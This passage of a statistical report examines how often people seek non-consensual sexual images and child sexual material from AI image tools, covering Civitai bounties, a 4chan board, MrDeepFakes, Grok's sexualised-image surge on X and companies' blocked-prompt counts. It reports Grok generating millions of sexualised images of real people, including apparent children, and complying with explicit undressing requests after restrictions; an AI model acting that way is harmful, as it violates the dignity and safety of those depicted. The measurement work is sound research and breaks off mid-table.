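Counting requests leaves out people who don't need help. Someone who can train an adapter has no reason to ask a stranger for one, and neither does someone who uses a "nudify" site, which turns an uploaded photograph of a person into a fake nude. *Mapping the ’Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, counted 181 such sites with over 40 million unique visitors a month. That total may count people more than once if they visit several sites, and not every visitor makes a picture. Even if only one in a thousand did, that would be 40,000 people a month, compared with about 310 requests of all kinds on Civitai's board.

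### Civitai's bounties

Civitai introduced bounties in late 2023, with rewards in the site's virtual currency at 1,000 units to the dollar. That November, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many of the early bounties were for the likenesses of celebrities and influencers, and at least one was for the likeness of a private person.

Ghosh and colleagues labelled 4,847 bounties, posted from October 2023 to January 2025, in two stages. They first used Civitai's ratings of the example images, which produced the 43% NSFW share mentioned earlier. They then used GPT-4.1 to assign a theme to each of the remaining 2,752 bounties, using both text and images. This raised the NSFW share to 48% by identifying bounties that asked for explicit content only in words.

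The true share may be higher. To help choose a model for the second stage, a human annotator had labelled 150 of the bounties without R-rated images and judged 31 of them (21%) to be NSFW. GPT-4.1 put only about 8% of all 2,752 such bounties in that category. If the annotator's 21% held for all 2,752, the overall share would be about 55%. The sample wasn't representative, since a third of it was requests for complete models, which are rare and more often NSFW than average. Even so, GPT-4.1 probably missed some NSFW bounties.

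The NSFW share rose steadily and passed half of weekly requests by September 2024. Part of the rise may be due to Civitai's August 2024 ban on bounties that asked for real people, nearly all of which had counted as safe for work. For example, if 1,000 bounties include 480 that are NSFW and 62 safe-for-work requests for real people, removing those 62 raises the NSFW share from 48% to 51%, even though the number of NSFW requests hasn't changed. The ban can't explain the whole rise, which began before it.

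Most bounties (62%) were for adapters, which are reusable tools, and 30% were for images. The two were about equally likely to be NSFW (47% and 49%), while the few requests for videos were NSFW more often (69%). The requester and anyone else who downloads an adapter can make any number of pictures with it, so the number of bounties is weak evidence of how many pictures resulted.

The bounties were small, averaging $6.00 for NSFW requests and $5.30 for the others, for a total of about $27,300. Ghosh and colleagues call these figures noisy lower bounds, because comments suggest that some requesters also paid several entrants unofficially. But the figures may also overstate what requesters paid, because they may include money that was offered and never awarded. Dividing the totals by the averages gives roughly 4,850 bounties, which is all of them, including the 14% that expired without an award.

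### How many bounties sought sexual images of real people?

Of the 323 bounties that asked for a real person, 299 counted as safe for work and 24 as NSFW. The 24 are 0.5% of all bounties, but that is a poor estimate of the share of requesters who wanted sexual images of a real person.

Only the example images determined how a request for a real person was classified. GPT-4.1 was instructed to check for a real person first, and for NSFW content only if it found none. A bounty with a harmless portrait and a description asking for nudes would therefore have been counted among the 299.

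The search for real people was also weaker among explicit bounties, where GPT-4.1 had only titles and descriptions. The annotator confirmed a real person in 1% of that group, compared with 11% of the safe-for-work group. The search could easily have missed an explicit bounty that showed a face without naming anyone. If real people were as common in the explicit group as in the safe-for-work group, about 230 bounties (4.7%) would have combined a real person with explicit examples. The actual number is probably lower, since Civitai's rules gave requesters a reason not to combine them.

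Those rules also encouraged people to leave a sexual purpose unstated. Most bounties for real people carried a notice that Civitai permitted only "worksafe" images of them. A requester could comply by asking for an ordinary likeness adapter, then make the sexual pictures at home, as Martin did in the example at the start. Hawkins and colleagues suspected similar concealment among people who upload likeness models.

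The August 2024 ban on requests for real people lowers both figures further, because the data cover about ten months before the ban and five after it. If bounties were spread evenly over time and the ban had stopped every such request, real people would have made up about 10% of bounties before it, and explicit requests for them about 0.8%. Some requests continued after the ban, so the earlier shares were probably somewhat lower. The data include only bounties that were still listed when they were collected, so any that Civitai had deleted are missing from both periods.

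Some errors could overstate misuse. An R rating can mean graphic violence instead of nudity, and an explicit example image may not show the person requested. In four of the 323 bounties, the requester claimed to want their own likeness or their spouse's, but nobody could verify this.

A defensible range for the share of bounties meant to produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is 0.5% to 7%. The low end counts only requests with explicit examples, while the high end assumes that all 323 requests for a real person were meant to produce sexual images. That is surely wrong for some of them, though the range also leaves out any requests the search missed. The data don't justify choosing a single figure within the range.

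### A free board on 4chan

Cui and colleagues studied a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation, where users post photographs and ask others to make sexual images of the people in them. They collected 80,366 posts in 3,661 threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026. They identified 16,876 of the posts (21%) as requests for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), or about 410 a day.

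GPT-4o-mini classified posts as requests or not, using the text, the thread's opening post and a label for whether any attached image was explicit. It was instructed that an ordinary photograph with little or no text was usually a request for nudification. This assumption is reasonable on this board, but it means some of the 16,876 posts counted as requests don't ask for anything in words. In a check of 200 posts, the model classified 95% correctly. At that error rate, the true share of requests would be about 16% of posts if every error was a false alarm, and about 26% if every error was a missed request.

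*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a much higher figure for the same board. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mainly studied how forum activity changed after a new US law, but they also labelled 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts by hand and found that 86.1% asked for AI-made NCII. The paper later mistakenly describes this as a share of all posts on the board, even though the sample contained only the first post of each thread. Most replies are comments or finished images, so the share among all posts is far lower.

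Counting threads would also miss most of the demand. At least 78% of the requests in the threads that Cui and colleagues collected must have come in replies, even if every thread opened with a request.

The number of requests also depends on who is offering to help. The five threads with the most requests were all started by users who regularly made images for others, and requests peaked when the most prolific of them opened new threads. Some of these users posted a menu of effects and rules about whom they would depict. The number of requests doesn't show whether people already wanted the images and were waiting for someone likely to make them, or got the idea from the offer.

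### A paid marketplace

MrDeepFakes was the largest open site for sexual deepfakes until it closed in May 2025. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyzes public forum posts collected from the site in October and November 2023, including 830 paid and 411 unpaid requests. In a random sample of 263 paid requests, about 96% were for sexual videos and only three were for a model, although the site had a section for model requests. On Civitai's board, by contrast, most people wanted an adapter, probably because Civitai's users already make their own images and need better tools, while the buyers on MrDeepFakes wanted someone else to do all the work.

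The average price was $87.50, but this is based on only 58 of the 2,863 paid requests and replies, because most buyers and sellers negotiated in private. Prices ranged from $1 to $1,500. A moderator had suggested the top figure as the cost of hiring a film effects artist for a scene that seemed impossible to make with AI.

Researchers who studied nudify sites, writing for USENIX, a computing association, compared the $87.50 with an average of $0.64 on those sites. They see a collapse in the barriers to making such material. That fairly describes what a buyer now needs to spend, but the $87.50 bought a custom video from a skilled person, while the $0.64 buys an automated result.

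### How often does someone fill the request?

The studies give very different answers, mainly because they define success differently:

| Board and period | What counts as success | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| MrDeepFakes, paid requests, to November 2023 | Someone replied | 95% |
| MrDeepFakes, unpaid requests, to November 2023 | Someone replied | 73% |
| Civitai, October 2023 to January 2025 | The requester awarded the reward | 84% |
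| 4chan, January to March 2026 | The thread contained NCII of the person requested | 23% |

A reply to a request on MrDeepFakes might mean only that a seller was looking for work. One seller replied to 531 requests, and the most active sellers often posted the same generic message each time. An award on Civitai is stronger evidence because the requester had to choose a winner.

On 4chan, Cui and colleagues used face recognition to compare the photograph in each request with the NCII in the same thread, or compared names if the request had no photograph. They expect the 23% to be too low, because the software can't match a face that is hidden or unclear. The method would also miss images that a provider sent privately. But it can overcount too. If five people in a thread ask for the same actress and someone posts one picture of her, all five requests count as filled.

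Cui and colleagues also identified 24,105 images and videos on the board as NCII, more than six for every request they could match. Providers must have made several items for some requests, filled others that the software didn't match, or posted material that nobody had asked for.

### Why these boards can't give a rate for AI users

Boards devoted to sexual fakes attract people who already want them, so the share of posters who request them there doesn't show how common that demand is among all users of image generators. If 900 of a board's 1,000 posters asked for NCII, the board's rate would be 90%, but those 900 people would be 0.09% of a million image-generator users, or 0.0009% of a hundred million. On 4chan even the number of requesters is unknown, because nearly all posts are anonymous and one person can ask many times.

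The boards are more useful for showing what their users want and what they will pay, though a site's rules affect which requests appear. About three-quarters of the 4chan requests were about people who weren't celebrities. MrDeepFakes officially allowed only celebrities, so much of that demand would not have appeared in its public requests.

Cheap self-service tools make these boards a less reliable guide to trends. Suppose 1,000 people a month each ask for one picture and a quarter of them get it, for a total of 250. If half of the 1,000 switch to a nudify site and make two pictures each, requests on the board fall by half, but the total rises to 1,125 pictures. The people who stay probably want something the automated sites do badly, such as a long or complicated video, so the remaining requests would also be less typical of overall demand.

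## What did public requests to Grok show?

At the turn of 2026, between 41% and 65% of the images Grok posted on X were sexualised, depending on who counted and how. In February and March, about 3% of the public conversations in which it made an image contained confirmed non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The definitions differ, so the real fall was smaller than these figures suggest, but the share of images showing people in very little clothing did drop from about half to under 10% by mid-January.

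This evidence reflects ordinary users more closely than request boards do, because anyone on X could summon Grok in the replies to any photo they saw.

### The surge and the restrictions

Grok has a public account on X. If a user replied to someone's photograph, mentioned the account and described a change, the account posted the edited picture in the same thread. Users increasingly asked it to undress people during December 2025, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. Late that month, X introduced a feature for editing any posted picture with one click.

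Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in The New York Times (*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, 2026) that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They date the surge to 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate dates the surge to 29 December, shortly after Musk announced one-click editing.

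The totals are consistent with both events having an effect. The Center, which campaigns against online abuse, gives a total of 4.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January. Subtracting the 4.4 million from 31 December on leaves roughly 200,000 for 29 and 30 December, or 100,000 a day. The daily number had been perhaps 16,000 in the preceding week, and it rose to nearly 500,000 after Musk's post. Both totals are rounded, so the 100,000 could be off by half.

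X restricted the account twice. On 8 or 9 January (reports differ, perhaps because of time zones), it limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January it announced that it had blocked the account from editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the block applied to paying users too.

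The European Commission announced an investigation into X on 26 January. The investigation was still open in early December, when Vergnolle called it a "critical stress test" of the EU's law on online platforms (*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026). In November, Oregon and Virginia sued the companies that run X and Grok.

### How many of the images were sexualised?

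Several groups sampled the surge while it was happening or soon after. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 of the account's images for AI Forensics and used one of Google's Gemini models to classify what each showed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images and also used an AI tool. Conger and her co-authors ran two models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to detect sexual content.

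The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted images by the hour. For CIR's *Grok’d*, a non-profit research group collected requests rather than images.

| Source | Period | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | A person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
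| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | A photorealistic person in a sexual pose or situation, or in underwear, swimwear or similar; sexual fluids | 65%, scaled to 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January, scaled to 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images | A sexualised image of a woman | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Images the account posted | Sexually suggestive or nudifying | About 6,700 an hour |
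| CIR | One hour, 7 January | 1,625 requests found by keyword | A sexualised request | 89% |

None of these results measures the rate of NCII. The Center saw neither the prompts nor the original photographs, so it couldn't tell whether the person pictured had agreed, whether the original picture was already sexualised, or whether Grok had invented the person. A swimmer who asked Grok to brighten her own holiday photograph would count in the first two rows.

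Bouchaud has some evidence that few people were editing their own pictures, since 97.5% of the replies that mentioned Grok were under somebody else's post. But that figure covers every kind of mention, including questions. A language model sorted 50,000 mentions and classed "at least a quarter" of them as requests for images. AI Forensics later described all 50,000 as prompts for images, which could overstate the number of such requests up to fourfold.

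The Center's 65% is higher than the New York Times's 41% partly because it includes sexualised images of people other than women. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images of people in minimal attire showed women. If the same was true of the Center's sample, sexualised images of women made up about 53% of all its images. The remaining 12-point difference is probably due to the Times using a stricter detector. Its article links to OpenAI's moderation tool, which may not treat every picture of a swimsuit as sexual, and describes the estimate as conservative.

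The Center's 65% is also less precise than a sample of 20,000 suggests. Sampling error is only about 0.7 percentage points either way, but the detector's own mistakes matter more. The Center gives its accuracy as an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged images that really are sexualised, with sensitivity (s):

F1 = 2 × P × s / (P + s)

true share = flagged share × P / s

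If precision and sensitivity are both 95%, the false alarms and the misses cancel out, and the true share is 65%. But an F1 of 95% could also come from 90.5% precision and perfect sensitivity, which would make the true share 59%, or from perfect precision and 90.5% sensitivity, which would make it 72%. The total could therefore be between 2.7 and 3.3 million images, assuming that the Center measured F1 on images representative of the full set.

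Oh's count is lower than the others. The account posted about 20,000 images an hour on average during those nine days, so 6,700 would be about a third. Her definition may have been narrower, or she may not have seen every image.

CIR's 89% figure combines its results for women (98% of 1,168 requests were sexualised) and men (66% of 457). It is weak evidence of how common such requests were, because the group searched for keywords linked to abuse. The sample equals only about 8% of the number of images Grok posted in an average hour.

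All of these counts are very large. Oh found that the other five leading websites for such content averaged 79 new images an hour. That figure presumably covers only public images, since outsiders can't count what people make privately on nudify sites. Conger and her co-authors compare their total with the 43,000 videos on MrDeepFakes at its peak. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but those were explicit videos, while many of the Grok images were stills of people in swimwear.

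### What happened after the restrictions

AI Forensics measured the account's output again on 13 and 14 January and found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10% of images, down from about half. This is the best evidence on the effect of X's restrictions, because the same group made both measurements and described them in the same terms. AI Forensics didn't state how many images the second figure covers.

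The drop came on or before the day X announced its block on revealing clothing. Either X had switched on filters before announcing them, as the wording of its statement suggests, or limiting the account to paying users had changed what people asked for.

The paywall alone probably doesn't explain the drop. Users with verified accounts, a paid feature, made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. For this change in users to explain the whole drop, fewer than 10% of verified users' images must already have shown minimal attire before the paywall. The share among other users would then have been about 65%, because the overall share was 53%. AI Forensics could check this by splitting its first sample by account type.

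The paywall reduced the number of images, which a percentage can't show. If verified users kept making about 108,000 images a day, as before, and fewer than 10% showed minimal attire, then the number of minimal-attire images fell from about 260,000 a day during the surge to under 11,000, a drop of more than 95%. The true drop would be smaller if many people subscribed to keep making images.

These findings apply only to Grok's public account on X. Conger and her co-authors found that Grok's own website and app still let people make sexual content in private. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok in January, and the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics doesn't explain how it chose the conversations, so this sample can't show how common such content is on Grok either.

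The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported that reporters who tested Grok after the restrictions still got sexualised pictures, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such material was still on Grok's platform. Some of the missing public requests may have been made privately instead.

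### The count of confirmed cases

Of these estimates, only the one by Fontana and colleagues considers the request and the resulting picture together. In late 2025 they asked X for data under the EU platform law that lets researchers request it. X declined, so from 19 February to 27 March 2026 they collected what any user could see.

Qwen3.5, an open AI model that reads text and images, classified each conversation in which Grok had made an image by whether the user explicitly asked for NCII and whether Grok complied. One annotator then reviewed every conversation for which both answers were yes.

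| Stage | Conversations | Share of those analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Public conversations collected | 2,039,067 | – |
| Grok made an image | 51,477 | – |
| Media still available, so analysed | 50,041 | 100% |
| Flagged by the model | 2,643 | 5.28% |
| Confirmed by the annotator | 1,526 | 3.05% |
| Confirmed, and about someone other than the user | 1,469 | 2.94% |

The published range of 2.94% to 3.05% reflects two ways of counting, not a margin of error. The higher figure includes 57 conversations in which users wrote as if they were the person in the picture, and the lower one leaves them out.

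The cases were spread over time. The share was in the low single digits on most days and peaked at slightly above 6%. The cases involved 839 users, or 4.2% of users in the data who had asked for an image, though some asked far more often than others.

Most requests were to edit an existing picture. About 60% of the confirmed conversations included a request to make someone's clothing more revealing, 54% to change it to a sexualised outfit, and 42% to remove clothing or increase nudity. A conversation could include several of these. Only 5% included a request specifically to replace someone's clothes with swimwear, although "bikini" had been one of the most prominent words in the requests Bouchaud collected in December.

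X's block may therefore have stopped requests for bikinis while letting similar requests through. Conger and her co-authors saw this soon after the block, when Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The evidence from February and March is weaker, because some requests for bikinis could have been counted only as requests for sexualised outfits.

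The company that runs Grok blamed users for "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and said it had acted promptly to tighten them, in a statement quoted by Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. AI Forensics, however, found that simple, direct prompts were enough to get such pictures during the surge. The 1,526 conversations all took place after both restrictions. But the company's statement concerns explicit images, and many of these cases involved revealing clothes.

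### How far off could the 3% be?

Sampling error alone would put the rate between about 2.9% and 3.2%. This range is too narrow if some users made many requests, because it treats every conversation as independent. Cases that the model missed could affect the rate much more than sampling error.

Three annotators checked 100 conversations the model had flagged and 100 it hadn't. Fontana and colleagues report that the model found 98.5% of the requests for NCII and 98.3% of the cases in which Grok complied, and conclude that it probably missed few cases. But half of the checked sample was flagged, compared with about 5% of all the analysed conversations, so missed cases make up a much smaller share of the relevant cases in the sample than in the full set.

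The two percentages are consistent with the model missing one of about 66 true requests and one of about 59 true cases of compliance. If both misses were in the same conversation, the model missed one case of NCII in 100 unflagged conversations. At that rate, the 47,398 unflagged conversations (50,041 − 2,643) would include about 474 missed cases. Adding these to the 1,526 gives 2,000, or 4.0% of the conversations analysed.

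One missed case in 100 unflagged conversations gives only a very rough estimate of how many were missed. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4% of unflagged conversations, or from about a dozen cases to nearly 2,600. The overall rate could therefore be as low as 3.1% or as high as 8.2%.

It is also uncertain whether the model missed exactly one case. The two misses could have been in different conversations that were both NCII, which would double the estimate of missed cases and raise the overall rate to 4.9%. Or neither conversation may have met both conditions, in which case the model missed no cases of NCII in this sample.

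The 1,436 conversations whose media had disappeared add a separate uncertainty:

| Assumption | Abusive conversations | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published count is complete | 1,526 | 50,041 | 3.05% |
| The model missed 1 in 100 unflagged conversations | 2,000 | 50,041 | 4.0% |
| It missed 5.4 in 100, the upper limit | About 4,100 | 50,041 | 8.2% |
| It missed none, but all the unavailable conversations were abusive | 2,962 | 51,477 | 5.8% |
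| It missed 5.4 in 100, and all the unavailable ones were abusive | About 5,540 | 51,477 | 10.8% |

The last two rows are extreme cases, since people delete pictures for many reasons. Even if 30% of the unavailable conversations were abusive, ten times the rate among the available ones, the overall rate would be only 3.8%. The most reasonable estimate is 3% to 5%.

The estimate depends on the annotators' judgement. The three who checked the sample sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person or was intimate at all. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was about 0.73, where 1 is perfect. A single person confirmed the final cases, and a stricter or more lenient reviewer would have produced a different total. Somewhat reassuringly, the three annotators' majority vote seems to have confirmed about 58 of the 100 flagged conversations, and the single annotator confirmed 58%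 of all those flagged.

The easiest way to improve the estimate would be to check more unflagged conversations. If annotators read 1,000 of them and found no NCII, there would probably be fewer than about 140 missed cases, and the rate would be below about 3.3%, leaving aside the unavailable media. Fontana and colleagues used one annotator for the final review to limit exposure to disturbing material, but this check should involve little exposure because nearly all of the unflagged conversations should be harmless.

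### Why over 50% became 3%

Bouchaud's 53% is about 17 times the later figure of 3.05%. AI Forensics' second measurement, using the same stated definition as its first, showed at least a fivefold fall by mid-January. The remaining difference, at most a little over threefold, comes from the different definition used for the 3.05% figure and everything that changed between mid-January and late February.

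Different definitions probably explain most of this remaining difference. Bouchaud counted pictures of anyone in minimal attire, while Fontana and colleagues required a real person, an explicit request for a sexualised picture, and a picture that fulfilled it. A picture of a fictional lingerie model would therefore count for Bouchaud but not for them. Nobody can apply the stricter definition to the published January figures, because the researchers who produced them didn't match each picture to its request.

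The reverse test could count how many of the 50,041 conversations from February and March produced a picture of a person in minimal attire. If the share were about 9%, the definition would explain a threefold difference. If it were 30%, the definition would explain a tenfold difference, and X's restrictions would have partly stopped working after mid-January.

Errors in sampling and detection can't explain the main fall, from 50% to 3%. Even the most extreme combination in the table gives 10.8%, and the highest share on any single day was just over 6%. Fontana and colleagues' accounts may have saved too many conversations from quiet hours, but no plausible imbalance would produce a fall that large. The unit of counting also changed from images to conversations, but this should make little difference because each conversation contained only one reply from Grok.

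The effect of the restrictions is harder to separate from fading interest. Thousands of people were copying each other's requests around New Year, and some would have stopped anyway. AI Forensics' two measurements, about two weeks apart, can't show how many. Daily shares for the first half of January would help. A sudden drop when the paywall or a filter was introduced would suggest that the restrictions worked, while a steady decline that began earlier would suggest fading interest. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and draw no conclusion about whether NCII rose or fell.

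Refusals also lower the measured share, even if what people want doesn't change. Suppose users make 1,000 image requests, including 100 for NCII, and Grok refuses 70 of the NCII requests but fulfils all the others. NCII then makes up 10% of requests but only 30 of the 930 images made (3.2%). The 3% from February and March has the same limitation, because the analysis covered only conversations in which Grok made an image.

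The two million conversations may contain many of the refusals, since each record includes Grok's reply. Running the same model on conversations without an image would give a first estimate of how often people asked and were refused. The estimate would miss requests that Grok did not answer, because those left no reply to collect.

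## How common are requests for hateful, violent or child sexual material?

About 0.5% of the images Grok posted on X during the surge were sexualised pictures of people who looked like children. Civitai counted about 0.03% of requests on its site as child safety violations. Hateful images are harder to count because whether a picture is hateful often depends on the words around it. All this material is rare enough in public data that a small detection error can change an estimate severalfold.

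### Why hardly anyone advertises a model for hate

Wang and colleagues found 23,947 models advertised for prohibited uses on eight sites, and only one was for hate, harassment or extremism. They searched for this category with ten keywords, as they did for nearly all the others, so a weaker search doesn't explain the result. But the count is very weak evidence of how many people want hateful images.

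People rarely need a special model to make such images, because base models can already draw well-known flags, uniforms, politicians and religious dress, which a user can combine in a prompt. An early study, *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu et al., 2023), examined how general-purpose models produce unsafe images and hateful memes, but not how often people ask for them.

Whether an image is hateful also depends on context. A picture of migrants in a crowded boat could illustrate a news story, but it becomes hateful if someone adds a caption comparing the passengers to vermin. Neither the prompt nor the model's page would contain anything hateful.

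Uploaders also have a reason not to advertise models for hateful content, because all seven sites with published policies forbid or restrict it. Only three restrict sexualised poses, the most common category in the study. Policy can't be the whole explanation, though, because all seven sites also restrict likenesses of real people, and uploaders openly advertised 935 models for those. Hateful images need no special model, which probably matters more.

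Violence, gore and horror account for about 936 models, which is 3.91% of the advertised models, not of all models. Most of these (731) were for cruel violence and abuse, but 197 were for horror, which many people enjoy as fiction and only one of the seven policies restricts. The category leaves out sexual violence. Wang and colleagues counted 949 models for coercive or illegal sexual acts under sex and nudity, slightly more than in the whole violence category.

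### Hate on X and in chatbot logs

ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, documented far-right users using AI tools to spread hateful content (2024). According to AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), Grok also produced Nazi and ISIS propaganda during the surge. Both show that people make this material, but neither gives a rate. AI Forensics could estimate one by labelling its 20,000 Grok images for extremist content, since it did not select them by subject.

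OpenAI's moderation tool labeled 0.4% of the text chatbot conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* as hate and 3.4% as sexual. In the publicly shared chatbot conversations that Yan and colleagues collected, the Detoxify classifier gave user messages an average score of 0.0021 for "identity attack" and 0.0252 for general toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

These are average scores, so 0.0021 doesn't mean that 0.21% of messages were attacks. But as with the Midjourney prompts, the average implies a limit: at most about 0.4% of user messages scored 0.5 or more. The true share of hateful messages could be higher, because a classifier can miss coded language, and this one covered only the languages it supports.

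### Sexualised images of children from Grok

The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of likely children in a random sample of 20,000 Grok images. From this, it estimated that Grok produced 23,338 such images over eleven days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The Center counted people "clearly under the age of 18", according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, so it probably left out many doubtful cases.

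AI Forensics reported a higher figure, 2%, but that is the share of Grok images showing anyone who appeared to be a minor, whether or not the image was sexual. The group gave the age limit as "18 years old or younger" in one account and under 18 in the other, a difference that matters because so many of the people in these images are young adults.

The Center's 0.5% is a better estimate of the share of images that sexualised children than the roughly 1% found by multiplying this 2% by the 53% of images that showed people in minimal attire. The Center looked for children and sexualisation in the same image. Multiplying the two percentages assumes that users asked for revealing clothes equally often for children and adults.

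### Apparent age and drawn characters

An invented person has no real age, and researchers usually can't check the age of a real person in an edited photograph, so they have to judge both from appearance. Software does this poorly. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025), published by Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, includes a statement from Metaphysic, a company that makes AI video for film studios. Metaphysic said its detectors for sexual content were about 95% accurate but its age-estimation tools generally did worse.

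Age-estimation errors matter most where many adults look close to 18. Wagner and Cetinic ran age-estimation software on a sample of Civitai images and found that the women's average estimated age was under 24. Suppose a set of 10,000 sexual images includes 50 of people who look 16 and 3,000 of adults aged 18 to 21. If the software mistakes 5% of those young adults for minors, it produces 150 false alarms, three times the number of real cases. A stricter cut-off would remove many of the false alarms but would also miss some of the 16-year-olds.

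Drawn characters are even harder to classify, because cartoon styles often give adults large eyes and small bodies. Civitai told Thorn that it had struggled to write consistent rules for stylised or anime-style children, and that it passes borderline cases to senior moderators (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025, *Safety by Design*). Wagner and Cetinic write that many AI images mix cartoon and photographic features, so sorting pictures into drawn and realistic also involves judgement.

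Red Hot Cyber reports that the Center separately estimated that Grok had made about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children. If all of these were sexualised, counting them would raise the share from 0.5% to about 0.7%.

It makes sense to report photorealistic pictures and drawings separately because their harms differ. A photorealistic picture may be an altered photograph of a real child. Portnoff points out that even if the child is invented, realistic fakes make it harder for police to find the real children who need help. A drawing is less likely to mislead investigators, but it can also depict a real child. The law on drawings varies between countries.

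### Models and training captions

Wang and colleagues put 1,105 models, or 4.6% of those advertised for prohibited uses, in a category for minors in sexual contexts. Two companies that run models for paying customers offered 136 models from this category, so people could use them without downloading them.

Some of the 1,105 models may have been counted by mistake. When the researchers examined errors by GPT-5, which sorted the models, they found that it often classified warnings against a use as advertisements for it. A model whose uploader wrote "do not use this to depict minors" could have been counted for that reason. The count must also miss models whose makers disguised their purpose, since anyone who openly advertises such a model risks prosecution and having the model removed. The published checks don't show which error is larger.

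Among the popular Civitai models whose training captions Wagner and Cetinic could read, about 5.6% had captions containing terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors, and 2.1% had captions containing a term for rape.

But many uploaders caption their images with automatic taggers trained on an anime image board whose vocabulary includes these terms. A tagger may apply one to a drawing of a small adult, and one such caption among hundreds is enough to put a model in the 5.6%. The figure shows how often these terms get into popular models, but is weaker evidence of how many uploaders wanted to make sexual images of children.

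### What Civitai and Invoke blocked

Civitai also runs some models on its own servers, where it can see every prompt. From April 2024 to January 2025, it detected 252,511 prompts that violated its child safety rules, which it said was 0.027% of all requests. That implies a total of about 935 million requests, so the other figures in Portnoff's report can be turned into rates too:

| What Civitai counted | Number | Share of requests |
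|---|---|---|
| Warnings shown to users | 1,262,555 | 0.14% |
| Prompts counted as violations | 252,511 | 0.027% |
| Images confirmed as child sexual abuse material (CSAM) | 178 | 0.00002% |

The first figure is about 7,000 times the last. Civitai shows warnings before it has established what a user intends, so some must have gone to people who didn't want abusive material. The 178 images are only those that got past the site's prompt blocks, were flagged by detectors that were 75% to 80% accurate, and were then confirmed by staff. The 252,511 prompts are therefore closer to a measure of demand.

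Even the middle figure may include other violations. In October 2024, Civitai reported more than 120,000 violating prompts, of which 100,000 indicated attempts to make CSAM, according to Thorn (2025). If the same proportion held in January, about 210,000 prompts, or 0.022% of requests, were such attempts.

The share of users who want this material is harder to work out, since a blocked user can try dozens of wordings, while others avoid Civitai's monitoring by running a model at home. Civitai's servers also didn't accept uploaded pictures, so the figures leave out attempts to alter photographs of real children, which Grok allowed. (All the companies' figures are their own, and Thorn didn't audit them.)

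By April 2025, Civitai's total had reached 338,292. The monthly average was therefore roughly 20,000 in the first six months, 44,000 in the next three, and 29,000 after that. These figures can't show whether demand rose and fell, because Civitai's traffic and filters may also have changed.

Invoke, a commercial image generator, had reported 73 violating prompts by October 2024, 2,822 by January 2025 and 3,302 by April. The jump to 2,822 came in the same quarter that Invoke replaced an outside company's monitoring tool with its own. Invoke said its tool was more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a case, so many of the additional detections may have come from the change of tool rather than from new demand.

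Other companies count uploads of known abuse images, which are different from requests to make new ones. Anthropic detected 859 such uploads in about a year, and Google reported more than 600 in prompts to its AI products in 2024. Neither figure comes with a total number of uploads, so neither gives a rate.

Companies' reports to the authorities are also a poor measure of how common these requests are. The Washington Times (2026) described a US Senate report that found some technology companies flooded investigators with harmless images of children or adults, while others left out details investigators needed. A rise in reports may just mean that a company has started reporting more cautiously.

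### How large a sample does a rare category need?

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 images on some service is abusive. A random sample of 20,000 will contain two abusive images on average, but any particular sample may contain more or fewer. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives the probabilities:

| Abusive images in the sample | Probability | Estimated rate |
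|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0% |
| 1 | 27% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 27% | 0.01% (correct) |
| 3 | 18% | 0.015% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 0.02% or higher |

About one sample in seven would contain no abuse, and another one in seven would give at least double the true rate. Finding no cases doesn't mean the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases in n images is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. A researcher who finds no cases in 20,000 images can therefore rule out only rates above about 3/20,000, or 0.015%.

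The precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of cases found, not on the number of images examined. A count of k cases has a standard error of about √k, so its 95% margin of error, as a fraction of the count, is 1.96/√k. To get this down to 20%, the researcher needs about 96 cases:

| True rate | Expected cases in 20,000 images | Sample needed for a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|
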